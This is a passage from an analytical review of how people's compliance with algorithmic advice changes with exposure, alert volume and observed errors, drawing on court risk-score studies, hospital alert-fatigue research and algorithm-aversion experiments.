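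Defendants just below the cut-off resemble those just above it in almost everything except the recommendation, so a jump in sentences at that point shows the recommendation's effect. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Fewer than half of all people recommended for diversion received it.

The 6 points give a rough value for J. The recommendation can prevent incarceration only where the judge would otherwise have imposed it. If judges would otherwise have incarcerated, say, three quarters of the people near the cut-off, compliance was $0.06/0.75 = 8\%$. The true figure could be higher, because a defendant still counts as incarcerated if the judge followed the advice by replacing prison with a short jail term. Still, this suggests compliance in the same low range as the Dane County estimates.

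Stevenson and Doleac estimated the overall effect by comparing eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the reform. Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not change, because shorter sentences for people with low scores offset longer ones for people with high scores. Use of the score appeared to decline over time, and Stevenson and Doleac infer that judges did not find it useful.

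The exposure model could still be consistent with this finding if judges saw the score too rarely to build it into their routine. About two thirds of felony cases were nonviolent, slightly more than half of those were eligible, and only about 70% of the apparently eligible defendants had a score on file. A typical judge would therefore have seen the nonviolent score in roughly a quarter of felony cases. The model predicts low compliance at such a share, but it does not predict a decline, because the share was zero before July 2002 outside the few pilot courts.

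Treating a Virginia court as one decision-maker with one history is also a problem. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions came from guilty pleas, and the prosecutor often shaped the sentence before the judge saw it. The scores were available during plea negotiations, so a decline in their use could reflect prosecutors' habits as much as judges'.

Judges also departed from the advice for reasons that more exposure would not remove. Young defendants get high scores because age predicts reoffending well, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. Adoption of the score raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and according to Stevenson and Doleac's simulations, full compliance would have raised it by 15 points. In the journal version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) describe the departures as systematic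 and say they suggest aims other than the algorithm's. A judge who thinks that a 19-year-old deserves a second chance will not change her mind because she sees the score more often, so such cases limit how large $a$ can be in the model.

Neither state's record follows the same people through a constant mix of cases, so neither isolates how J changes over time. They do show that years of routine use need not produce high compliance. In a wider review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi similarly find that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

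### Where reliance grows with use

Research on automation provides contrary evidence. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people steer a simulated aircraft, manage its fuel and catch any engine faults missed by an automated system that monitored the gauges. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than people whose system varied in reliability. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, people caught failures well in both conditions.

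The researchers called this complacency. As in the exposure model, steady experience with a machine increases dependence on it, but here the participants depended on it because they were busy and stopped checking, not because they weighed its judgement against their own and sided with it. In the notation used here, they no longer formed a default decision. This still counts as compliance under the formula for J, which compares what people decided with what they would have decided without the machine.

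This may explain part of the contrast with the courts. A judge has to read the file and decide every case, whatever the score, so there is less checking to skip. Someone who monitors a system alongside other work can save effort by trusting it, and they save more when the system covers more of the work. If this is right, sensitivity to the advised share depends on how much work the advice lets people avoid, and we can learn little about a radiology department from a courtroom value of $a$. The 1993 experiment does not test this for advice on separate cases, and it covered a few sessions rather than months.

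Wang and Baiocchi simulate three patterns of behaviour, including growing automation bias. They chose the patterns to reflect behaviour that researchers have reported in practice, but they assume that the bias grows. The simulations therefore show how much such growth would distort a trial, but not how common or how fast it is.

### When exposure changes the default decision

All of this assumes that past advice affects only how people respond to new advice. It may also change what they decide without advice. For example, the judge who learns to guess the score makes decisions closer to the recommendation, while a person who loses practice may move away from it.

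The best-known evidence for lost practice comes from colonoscopy. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible polyps on the screen. They compared examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with later ones that, depending on the date, were still done without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

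The drop is large, but the study was observational. It had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so changes in patients, workload or routine over the same months could explain some of the drop. A few months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have paid less attention on days when the system was off, which would be easier to reverse. In either case, the change was in their unaided decisions, not in their compliance with advice.

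A drop of this kind can mislead anyone who measures compliance by agreement rates. Suppose that doctors who have never used a tool agree with its recommendations in 70% of cases when the recommendations are hidden, and in 76% when they first see them. After a year of use, they agree in 60% of cases without seeing the advice and in 68% with it.

| | Agreement without advice | Agreement with advice | Compliance |
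|---|---|---|---|
| Before any exposure | 70% | 76% | 0.06 / 0.30 = 0.20 |
| After a year of use | 60% | 68% | 0.08 / 0.40 = 0.20 |

Compliance is the same in both rows. But someone who tracked only agreement with the advice would see it fall from 76% to 68% and conclude that the doctors had grown tired of the tool. Someone who looked only at the gap between advised and unadvised cases would see it widen from 6 to 8 points and conclude that the doctors were relying on the tool more. Comparing the 68% with the original 70% would give a negative J.

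The correct calculation needs agreement rates, both with and without advice, for people with the same past exposure. A trial can obtain them by withdrawing the tool from some of its regular users at a random time. Wang and Baiocchi call the difference between these users and people who never had the tool the skilling effect. They define it by outcomes such as patients' health, but it can also be calculated for agreement with the recommendation. Their habituation effect is not enough on its own, because it can come from a change in J, in the default decision, or in both. In the example, agreement is 8 points lower among habituated doctors than among first-time users, and the whole difference comes from the default decision.

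Few trials of algorithmic assistance could supply these numbers. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 such trials, and only 51 took any account of how people's behaviour changes with repeated use.

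## How compliance changes with the number of high-risk predictions

A high-risk prediction usually calls for something extra, such as a bed, a blood test or a home visit. In their capacity constraint model, Raji and Liu assume that people can respond to only so many of these predictions, so compliance falls as they accumulate. In the linear version, expected compliance is

$$J = b - a\,p\,g$$

where $p$ is the advised share and $g$ is the high-risk share, the fraction of predictions that flag the case as high risk. Take a doctor with $b = a = 0.8$ who gets a prediction for every patient. She follows 72% of the advice that conflicts with her default if the tool flags 10% of patients, and 24% if it flags 70%.

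An institution can set $g$ by choosing the score at which the tool raises a flag. If the model is right, a hospital that lowers this score to catch more patients also makes its staff less willing to act on each flag.

The history term is a share of past cases, but capacity is usually an amount per day. Suppose two doctors work equal shifts. One sees 40 patients and gets flags on 10% of them, or four flags. The other sees ten patients and gets flags on 30%, or three. The model predicts lower compliance for the second doctor, although the first has more flags and less time for each patient. If the records have timestamps, a modeller can replace the share with the number of flags in the current shift.

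### Beds, attention and repetition

"Capacity" can mean several things here, and they lead to different models.

Compliance may fall as high-risk predictions increase because the person runs out of means to act on them. A nurse who agrees with every sepsis alert cannot put a ninth patient into eight beds. Her compliance depends on how many beds are free now, not on her past cases, so it should recover as soon as a patient leaves.

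The person may instead be too busy to read the alert. In that case, compliance depends on what else needs attention in the same few minutes, and it should recover when the shift gets quieter.

People may also respond less to a message they have seen many times. Someone who has dismissed the same message fifty times may dismiss it again even on a quiet day with empty beds. Rest between shifts would not help much, but a new message might. Of the three explanations, this one comes closest to what a history term describes, because the response depends on past cases.

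The explanations also differ on low-risk predictions. J covers all conflicting advice, so in the model a run of high-risk flags makes people equally unwilling to follow a low-risk prediction. This is plausible if people have stopped reading the advice, but it fits poorly with a shortage of beds, since a doctor on a full ward has good reason to follow advice that a patient can safely go home.

| What runs out | When compliance with high-risk flags should recover | Expected compliance with low-risk advice |
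|---|---|---|
| Means to act | When a bed or a colleague becomes free | Unchanged or higher |
| Attention | When fewer things compete for it | Lower |
| Novelty | When the message changes | Lower only if that advice is repetitive too |

A modeller can allow for this by giving high-risk and low-risk advice separate compliance rates.

Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* mention time pressure, information overload and bad timing. One participant described opening a chart with a specific goal and getting an alert about the patient's resuscitation status, which was not a priority at that moment. That alert would be ineffective even if it were the only one that day, so its timing lowers baseline compliance rather than adding to the effect of alert volume.

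The model fits hospitals better than courts, because a judge who follows a high-risk prediction and imposes cash bail spends little extra time on the case and does not run the jail. Raji and Liu still illustrate the model with the Dane County data because they found no other complete, publicly available data from such a trial.

### A falling total or a plateau

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 cases a month, each with a prediction, and staff would not act on any flagged case without the flag, so every flag conflicts with the default decision. The table compares the linear model ($b = a = 0.8$) with a hard limit, under which staff are willing to act on 80% of flags but can take only 100 actions a month.

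| Cases flagged | Linear model: compliance | Linear model: flags followed | Hard limit: compliance | Hard limit: flags followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72% | 72 | 80% | 80 |
| 30% | 56% | 168 | 33% | 100 |
| 50% | 40% | 200 | 20% | 100 |
| 70% | 24% | 168 | 14% | 100 |

Compliance falls in both models, so an analyst who tracks only the override rate cannot tell them apart. The number of followed flags can. Under the hard limit it rises to 100 and stays there, while in the linear model it rises to 200 and then falls. (The threshold version is more abrupt. With a cut-off of 40%, staff would follow all 300 flags in the second row and none in the last two.)

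Limited capacity does not easily explain a fall in the total number of actions. If staff managed 200 actions when the tool flagged half the cases, they could also have managed 200 when it flagged 70%. If they took only 168, something else must have changed, such as their attention or their opinion of the tool.

The test is less conclusive in the other direction. When every case gets advice, the linear total is $1000\,g\,(b - a g)$, which is highest at $g = b/2a$. If $a$ is less than half of $b$, the total never falls. With $b = 0.8$ and $a = 0.3$, for example, it rises to 500 when the tool flags everybody. The curve is also nearly flat around its peak. In the table's example, staff follow 192 flags when the tool flags 40% of cases, 200 at 50% and 192 at 60%, which would look like a plateau in real data. A useful test therefore needs flag rates that are far apart, such as 50% and 90%, where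 the linear model predicts 200 and 72 followed flags.

When the number of actions levels off, fewer of the patients who need treatment can end up receiving it. Suppose that 60 of the 100 patients flagged at a strict cut-off need treatment, and that a looser cut-off flags 300 patients, of whom 90 need it. Suppose also that staff treat 80 patients under the strict cut-off and 100 under the looser one. If they act on flags in the order they arrive, about 48 of the patients they treat under the strict cut-off need treatment, compared with about 30 under the looser one. Staff can avoid this loss by picking out the most urgent flags, but only if they still have the attention to do so.

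Raji and Liu cite economists in support of their model, but the paper they cite, *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions* (Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues, 2024), predicts the plateau. It studies programmes in which a limited number of staff help people who slip out of a desired state. Its main example is Keheala, a Kenyan service that reminds tuberculosis patients by phone to take their medicine and has supporters contact those who stop confirming that they have taken it.

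In their model, people slip at rate $\lambda$ and recover unaided at rate $\tau$. Each staff member contacts people at rate $\mu$, and a contact succeeds with probability $p_c$. While there are enough staff for everyone who needs help at a given moment, the effect per enrolled person is constant. Once there are too few, the effect per person in a large programme is approximately

$$\frac{M}{N}\cdot\frac{\mu\,p_c}{\lambda + \tau}$$

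with $M$ staff and $N$ people enrolled. Multiplying by $N$ gives the total effect, and $N$ drops out. With the values that Boutilier and colleagues use for illustration ($\lambda = 0.4$, $\tau = 0.35$, $\mu = 3$, $p_c = 0.1$), ten staff reach their limit at about 26 people. From then on, the programme keeps four more people in the desired state at any time than there would be without it, whether it enrols 30 people or 300.

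The staff in this model work at the same speed however long the queue gets, and they never doubt whether a person needs help. The model therefore describes the effect of limited resources, not of staff losing attention or becoming desensitized. Raji and Liu acknowledge that providing a service differs from making a decision, but they still treat the paper as support for the claim that compliance falls with past exposure.

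The queueing model also matters for trial planning. Boutilier and colleagues show that if staff numbers stay fixed, recruiting more people beyond a certain point makes an effect harder to detect, because the effect per person shrinks faster than the statistical noise. They point to HeartStrong, a trial that gave heart attack survivors reminders, staff support and pill bottles that track use. The trial found no effect on adherence or readmission. A later analysis of its data found that limited capacity had affected when people received support, and that those who received it quickly were more likely to start taking their medicine again. A trial of risk alerts could fail in the same way, so its report should state how many flags each staff member received and how soon they could respond.

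Raji and Liu test their model only by simulation. They varied the cut-off for a high-risk PSA score from 3 to 6 and recalculated the judge's decisions under the model. In the main text, they report that a lower cut-off, which produces more recommendations to detain, reduced the measured effect of advice on decisions. In the appendix, they report that the effect seemed to be higher. Either result is possible in principle, because more flags give judges more recommendations to follow but reduce compliance with each, so the effect rises with the flag rate up to a peak and then falls. Because the simulation assumes that compliance falls as flags increase, it cannot show whether real judges behave this way.

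### What override rates measure

Hospitals have recorded responses to alerts for decades, mostly to drug safety alerts that warn of allergies or dangerous combinations. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review in which clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of alerts, depending on the study.

For these alerts, the acceptance rate is close to compliance as defined here. The alert appears after the clinician has entered an order, which is the default decision, and always conflicts with that order. Agreement without advice is therefore roughly zero, and the formula for J reduces to the acceptance rate. The range in the review thus corresponds to compliance of 4% to 54%. The acceptance rate cannot be used this way for a reminder to offer a vaccine, because the doctor may have planned to offer it anyway.

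A high override rate is not evidence of fatigue. If clinicians override 90% of alerts from the first day, then $b$ is 0.1 and the volume of alerts may have no effect. In an older systematic review, van der Sijs and colleagues found override rates of 49% to 96% and no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the percentage overridden. Bryant and colleagues later found no correlation either. Comparisons like these can miss a real effect, because hospitals with many alerts may also differ in their patients, software and quality of warnings. The results are still evidence against the idea that volume alone explains why overrides are so common.

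The reason for an override would be more informative. Singh and colleagues divide overrides into five types. A clinician may know something about the patient that is not in the record, or may disagree on the same facts. They may agree but lack the time, staff or tools to act. A local protocol may take priority, or the clinician may lack the skill or confidence to carry out the recommendation. A shortage of time, staff or tools should increase the number of clinicians who agree but cannot act, without changing the number who disagree.

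Clinicians do not normally label their overrides this way, so Singh and colleagues propose inferring the type from patterns in the data. They work for a company with a live deployment, and their paper presents a framework without validating it. It would be simpler to add a button for "agree, but cannot act now". This would mean another click for clinicians who already have too many, but a hospital could limit the burden by showing the button on a random sample of alerts.

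The distinction matters for anyone who retrains a tool on its overrides. Singh and colleagues warn that if doctors reject a correct recommendation because they lack the skill to carry it out, a naive system learns to stop making it. Similarly, if doctors override recommendations because a ward is full, the system would learn to predict that patients there do not need a bed.

### Workload and repeated alerts in primary care

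*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) is the most detailed test of these explanations. It covers 112 clinicians at a network of community health centres in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. The data include about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening, and about 326,000 drug alerts. A reminder counted as accepted if the clinician clicked "accept" or opened its suggested set of orders. The median clinician accepted 19% of reminders and almost no drug alerts.

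Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians' average acceptance rates, adjusting for other characteristics. Each additional reminder per patient visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate (rate ratio 0.70, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.82). Clinicians who received more than the median of 3.2 reminders per visit accepted 15.8% of reminders, compared with 26.7% for the others. Acceptance did not visibly differ with the amount of work. It was 21.8% among clinicians with more visits a year than the median and 20.6% among those with fewer.

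This looks like good evidence that alerts reduce acceptance of one another, but it does not show whether the total number accepted falls or levels off. If clinicians accept a fixed number of reminders per visit, an increase from two reminders to four halves the acceptance rate. Applying the estimated effect once for each added reminder gives almost the same result, $0.70^2 = 0.49$. The predictions differ clearly only at higher volumes. Going from three reminders to six changes the number accepted by a factor of $2 \times 0.70^3 \approx 0.69$, a fall of 31%, whereas a fixed limit would give no change. However, the confidence interval runs from a fall of 57% to a rise of 10%, which includes no change.

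The direction of causation is also uncertain. If a reminder recurs until somebody provides the overdue care, clinicians who ignore reminders will receive more of them, so low acceptance would cause high volume rather than the reverse. The same problem affects the finding that acceptance was 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats, which are reminders the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year.

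Clinicians may override repeated alerts even if the repetition has not made them less attentive. When they overrode a reminder the first time, they overrode later instances for that patient 88% of the time, compared with 52% when they accepted the first one. For drug alerts, the rates were 99.9% and 58%. A doctor who had a good reason to override an alert probably still has that reason when the alert repeats. Software that stopped repeating these alerts would save time whatever the reason for the overrides.

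The lack of a workload effect is weaker evidence than it seems, because the number of visits a year mostly reflects how many hours a clinician works, and a part-time doctor can have very rushed days. Ancker and colleagues had no data on time pressure or interruptions, so their study provides little evidence about attention within a shift. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit were also more likely to accept reminders (rate ratio 1.91), which is the opposite of what the attention account would lead us to expect, since both kinds of message compete for the same time. Ancker and colleagues suspect that this result comes from an unmeasured difference between patients, such as how many drugs they take.

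Ancker and colleagues tested whether clinicians became less responsive to reminders over time by following six reminders from the month of their launch, with data on 46 clinicians. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65. It probably fell because patients later in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then declined slowly, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern. Six reminders is a small sample. These clinicians also typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have become less responsive to reminders in general long before the new ones appeared.

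In a 2012 study of alerts that asked doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial, Embi and Leonard did find that the response rate fell, from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. Ancker and colleagues put this decline at 2.7% a week, but those endpoints imply closer to 1% a week. Recruitment alerts are a special case because they ask doctors to do researchers a favour, and doctors may have run out of willing patients as well as tired of the alerts.

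Differences between people were larger than any of these effects. After adjustment, nurse practitioners were about 4.6 times as likely as physicians to accept a drug alert, though acceptance was below 1% in both groups. Researchers who compare clinicians with different alert volumes can easily mistake such differences in $b$ for an effect of volume. When acceptance is this low, fatigue can also hardly reduce it further. Similarly, a participant in the hospital interviews said that no fatigue was involved because staff did not rely on the current alerts.

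### What happens when hospitals remove alerts

The most direct test is to remove some alerts and see whether people become more willing to accept the rest. Ancker and colleagues cite a before-and-after study by Simpao and colleagues at a children's hospital. After the hospital retired irrelevant drug interaction alerts, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%, which means their acceptance rate doubled from 7% to 14%.

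That result could occur without any change in behaviour. If pharmacists accept seven of 100 alerts and the hospital then removes 50 that everybody overrides, the acceptance rate rises from 7% to 14%, even though the pharmacists still accept the same seven. Showing that the change relieved fatigue would require comparing how often people accepted the remaining alerts before and after it.

Paterno and colleagues came closer to this in a 2009 comparison of two hospitals that used the same drug interaction rules. One hospital sorted alerts by severity and showed the least serious ones without interrupting the clinician, while the other interrupted for every alert. For moderately serious interactions, clinicians accepted 29% of alerts at the first hospital and 10% at the second. Because these alerts were similar in severity, the mix of alerts explains less of the gap. But the study covered only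 two hospitals, which may have differed in many other ways. For the most serious interactions, acceptance was 100% and 34%, but the first hospital did not let clinicians continue with those orders, so this gap doesn't measure clinicians' willingness to accept alerts.

Removing ignored alerts also helps to distinguish between the explanations. An ignored alert doesn't take up a bed or a nurse, so removing it doesn't free resources for acting on other alerts. If acceptance of the remaining alerts rises, the cause must be fewer demands on attention, less habituation or a better opinion of the tool. A convincing trial would remove low-value alerts on randomly chosen wards and compare responses to the same set of remaining alerts on all wards.

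Even this would not separate the effect of volume from that of accuracy, because hospitals usually retire their least accurate alerts. Research on newer monitoring devices has the same problem. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review aimed at nursing, found 48 studies that examined alerts. The effects were mainly negative in 30, positive in 14 and mixed in four. Several studies linked frequent, unspecific alerts to slower or missing responses, and in some cases staff switched alarms off. But the frequent alerts in these studies were also often false or required no action, and even a few false alarms can lower compliance by causing distrust.

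### When busy people follow more advice

All the explanations so far predict that overloaded people follow less advice. But Raji and Liu note that the evidence is mixed and that people short of time or energy may rely on an algorithm instead of thinking for themselves.

In a 2012 review of research on automation bias, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt listed workload, task complexity and time pressure among the conditions that encourage it. Snyder, Keppler and Leider likewise link heavier customer load to greater reliance on algorithms among service workers. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that people accepted fewer wrong AI recommendations when the interface made them think first, for example by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's. This suggests that people often follow advice to save effort, but it is only indirect evidence about workload because the experiment did not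 vary how busy they were.

As with the simulated aircraft in the 1993 experiment, it may matter whether following the advice saves work or creates it. An alert that calls for a transfer to intensive care creates work. A draft diagnosis that needs only a signature saves it. Xiao (2026), in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, models the second situation. A doctor can confirm the AI's recommendation in five minutes or make an independent diagnosis in ten, and pays a share $\theta$ of the loss if the diagnosis is wrong. She confirms the AI's recommendation if the effort saved is at least as large as her expected extra liability:

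$$k_I - k_A \ge \theta\,L\,(h - q)$$

Here $k_I$ and $k_A$ are the effort required for independent and AI-assisted work, $h$ and $q$ are their respective accuracies, and $L$ is the loss from an error. Xiao assumes that $k_I - k_A = 60$, $L = 2{,}000$, $h = 0.95$ and $q = 0.90$. With these values, the doctor confirms as long as she bears no more than 60% of the loss.

In Xiao's model, a longer queue of patients raises compliance by changing the policy of the platform that employs the doctor, not her psychology. The platform needs at least nine doctors for 50 patients an hour if they work independently, but only five if they confirm AI output. As congestion grows, it has more reason to keep the doctors' liability low enough that they confirm. If a long queue also made the doctor's own time more valuable, so that the effort saved was worth 90, she would confirm even while bearing 90% of the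 loss.

Models of limited attention address the psychology more directly. They assume that people decide how much effort to put into finding out the truth, and that when the effort required is too great, people take whatever action looks best given what they already know. A simple version shows when a heavier workload should raise or lower compliance.

Suppose that an alert is right with probability $v$. Acting on a correct alert gains 10, acting on a false one loses 2, and ignoring an alert yields 0. The clinician can check the case first and then act only if the alert is right. Checking loses 0.5 on a quiet day and 2.5 on a busy one. By default, she does not act. On a busy day, acting may also take time from other patients, which loses 3, or save time, which gains 1.

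| Probability that the alert is right | Quiet day | Busy day, acting takes no extra time | Busy day, acting takes time | Busy day, acting saves time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Checks, follows 30% | Follows all | Ignores all | Follows all |
| 10% | Checks, follows 10% | Ignores all | Ignores all | Follows all |

In every column, she stops checking alerts on the busy day. She then follows them all or ignores them all, depending on whether following unchecked is worthwhile on average. If acting takes no extra time, it is worthwhile when $10v > 2(1 - v)$, so more than about 17% of alerts must be right. If acting takes time from other patients, at least 42% must be right, so she ignores even the better alert. The same increase in workload can therefore move compliance from 30% to 100% or to zero. Applying one negative coefficient to all alerts in a hospital would average over these opposite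 effects.

The example also shows that compliance can fall with $g$ without any fatigue. A tool that flags more patients usually includes less certain cases, which lowers $v$. If $v$ drops from 30% to 10%, a busy clinician for whom acting takes no extra time switches from following every alert to ignoring every alert, even if she receives no more alerts than before.

Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt develop a fuller model of limited attention in *Human and Machine* (2024). The machine provides accurate but sometimes incomplete information, which the person can take in without effort. They find that this input always improves overall accuracy, though it can make certain errors, such as false positives, more common. It can also make people think harder when their attention is most limited, for instance by time pressure.

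In the simple example, a patient's risk without an alert might be 2%. The expected benefit of a check is then only 0.2, which does not justify effort valued at 0.5. An alert that raises the estimated risk to 10% makes the check worthwhile. Someone with attention to spare might have checked the patient anyway, so the alert adds effort mainly for people who would otherwise have checked nothing. The model assumes that reading the machine's output takes no effort, so it does not cover cases where the alerts themselves use up the clinician's attention.

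## How observed errors lower compliance

A person who has just seen an algorithm get a case wrong may be less willing to follow it in the next one. Raji and Liu call this the low trust model. If errors count as a share of all past cases, the linear version gives expected compliance of

$$J = b - a\,p\,e$$

where $p$ is the advised share and $e$ is the error rate.

Suppose a clinician gets a prediction in each of ten cases, and the third and seventh predictions are wrong. The table uses $b = 0.5$ and $a = 0.4$ for the linear version and, for the threshold version, a cut-off of 0.24, above which compliance is 0. In the last column, the two errors occur in the first two cases instead.

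| Case | Prediction | Share of errors so far | Linear J | Threshold J | Linear J, errors in cases 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | none yet | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Right | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 3 | Wrong | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 4 | Right | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 5 | Right | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 6 | Right | 0.20 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.34 |
| 7 | Wrong | 0.17 | 0.43 | 1 | 0.37 |
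| 8 | Right | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.39 |
| 9 | Right | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 10 | Right | 0.22 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.41 |

In the linear model, the first error, in case 3, lowers compliance by 13 percentage points. The second, in case 7, lowers it by only 5, because each case then makes up one seventh of the average rather than one third. Correct predictions raise compliance again only by reducing the share of errors, whereas in other models correct advice rebuilds trust directly. The order of the errors matters while the average covers few cases, but makes no difference from case 8 onwards. Mean compliance over the ten cases is 0.43 with the errors in cases 3 and 7, and 0.31 with both errors at the start.

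### Two conditions that courts do not meet

The formula applies only if the decision-maker learns the outcome of each case before deciding the next one, and if the decision neither hides nor changes that outcome. Raji and Liu state both conditions and acknowledge that pretrial detention, their main example, does not meet them.

The model can be adjusted fairly easily for delayed outcomes. If outcomes arrive $L$ cases late, the history term can use only the cases up to $i - L$. A judge who hears seven cases a day and learns the outcomes after 60 court days would always be about 420 cases behind, so a change in the tool's accuracy would take months to affect compliance.

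Errors are harder to observe when outcomes are hidden. Nobody can see whether a jailed person would have missed court or committed a crime if released, so a judge can learn that a high-risk prediction was wrong only by overriding it. Suppose a tool flags 100 people whom a judge would otherwise release, and 70 of them would cause no trouble. A judge who follows 20% of the flags, regardless of who would cause trouble, releases 80 people and sees about 56 wrong flags, while one who follows 80% releases 20 people and sees about 14. The more sceptical judge sees four times as many errors from the same tool and, under the model, becomes even more sceptical.

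An analyst can accidentally produce the reverse pattern by using data that record "no new offence" for everyone in detention. Each flag that the judge followed then looks like a wrong prediction, so the trusting judge has 94 apparent errors and the sceptical judge has 76.

Some diagnoses come closer to meeting both conditions. If a tool predicts whether a blood culture will grow bacteria, and a nurse draws the blood before the first dose of antibiotics, the result arrives whatever the doctor decides, and treatment cannot change it. The result takes a day or more, which is short compared with a criminal case. Raji and Liu suggest that the conditions may also roughly hold for sepsis alerts, but only if the clinician can still determine the patient's condition after treatment. When early antibiotics stop an infection from developing, a correct alert can look like a false alarm.

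Raji and Liu nonetheless run the model on the Dane County data, replacing some of the algorithm's recommendations with correct ones to simulate a more accurate tool. They report that a 10% boost raises accuracy from about 54% to about 67%. Changing one recommendation in ten can add at most ten percentage points, so either at least one of these figures is wrong or the description is incomplete. This simulation, like their high-risk one, assumes that compliance falls, so it cannot test whether it does.

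### What people take for an error when they cannot see the outcome

People who never learn whether an algorithm's predictions were right may judge it by how often it disagrees with them. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested this with 301 online workers, who predicted whether speed daters would want to meet their date again. Each worker made a prediction, saw the model's, and could then revise their own.

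The first 20 tasks were ones on which most people feel confident. Three groups of workers saw models that were all 70% accurate but agreed with the workers' first answers on about 45%, 67% or 90% of these tasks. The next ten tasks were harder, and all groups saw identical predictions. On these, workers whose model had agreed with them more often switched to its answer more often. The lowest and highest groups differed by about half a standard deviation, and a difference also appeared when the model was wrong. Nobody received any feedback, so the workers must have judged the model by their own opinions.

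A modeller can represent this by letting each conflict with the default decision count as an error. The history term then depends on the decision-maker's own accuracy. If the person is right with probability $h$ and their mistakes are independent of the tool's, the two will conflict in a share of cases equal to

$$q = (1 - h) + (2h - 1)\,e$$

For a specialist who is right 90% of the time, a perfect tool's advice conflicts with their own judgment in 10% of cases, and advice from a tool with a 20% error rate conflicts in 26%. For someone who is right 60% of the time, the figures are 40% and 44%, so the perfect tool looks almost as bad as the flawed one. Someone who is right half the time ($h = 0.5$) learns nothing about the tool from disagreement. In practice, the person's and the tool's mistakes are rarely independent, and a tool that tends to make the same mistakes as the person will look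 better than it is.

Experiments by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, fit this account. Students answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant based on OpenAI's since-retired language model GPT-4.5. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. It argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the condition. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer.

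In one experiment, 128 students got no feedback. In the fifth conversation, they adopted the assistant's answer 90% of the time if it had always been right in the first four, 88% if it had been right in half of them, and 89% if it had always been wrong. The experiment was designed so that the assistant disagreed with every student in exactly two of the first four conversations. If people judge an adviser by how often it disagrees with them, all three groups would have judged the assistant on the same record.

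Disagreement is unlikely to be the only cue. In the first conversation, before the assistant had any record, students across this experiment and a similar one adopted true answers 84% of the time and false ones 57%. They felt confident about these questions, so they probably noticed some bad arguments. But Jones and colleagues found no sign that noticing them made students warier in the fifth conversation, although students rated the always-right assistant as wrong less often than the other assistants.

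In a further experiment by Lu and Yin, confident disagreements reduced reliance if people agreed with the model mainly on tasks they felt sure about, but had no effect if they agreed with it mainly on tasks they found difficult. People therefore respond to more than the number of disagreements.

### The algorithm aversion experiments

The claim that errors make people avoid algorithms predates all of these models. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) traces it to 2002 work by Dzindolet and colleagues and to the best-known source, *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015).

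In the first of Dietvorst and colleagues' five studies, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done. Some first saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model and the true results, some made 15 forecasts of their own, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students. In two later studies, 410 and 1,036 people forecast airline passenger numbers by state. Another study, with 354 people, offered a choice between the model's forecasts and a different person's.

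The model was more accurate than the people in every study, yet people who had seen its results chose it less often. Based on the published test statistics, the gap between people who saw both kinds of forecast and people who never saw the model's was at most about 41 percentage points in the first study, 13 and 16 in the airline studies and 24 in the last. Most people who saw both kinds of forecast saw the model do better. The gap between these people and those who never saw the model's forecasts was statistically significant in the larger airline study but not in the smaller one. Dietvorst and colleagues ran the larger study as a replication because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results.

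These findings support a weaker claim than the one in the low trust model. The algorithm's forecasts of student performance were off by about 23 percentiles on average, and fewer than one in five came within five percentiles of the truth. If every forecast outside that range counts as an error, a participant who saw 15 forecasts saw about 12 errors. The study compared people who saw many errors with people who saw no performance, so it doesn't show how compliance changes with the error rate. The instructions had also described the algorithm as sophisticated, so participants may have been correcting a high expectation. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that people would become more likely to choose an algorithm if they saw that it was sufficiently accurate.

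The measure also differs from J because participants made one choice that applied to all the paid forecasts, while a clinician can decide separately whether to follow each alert.

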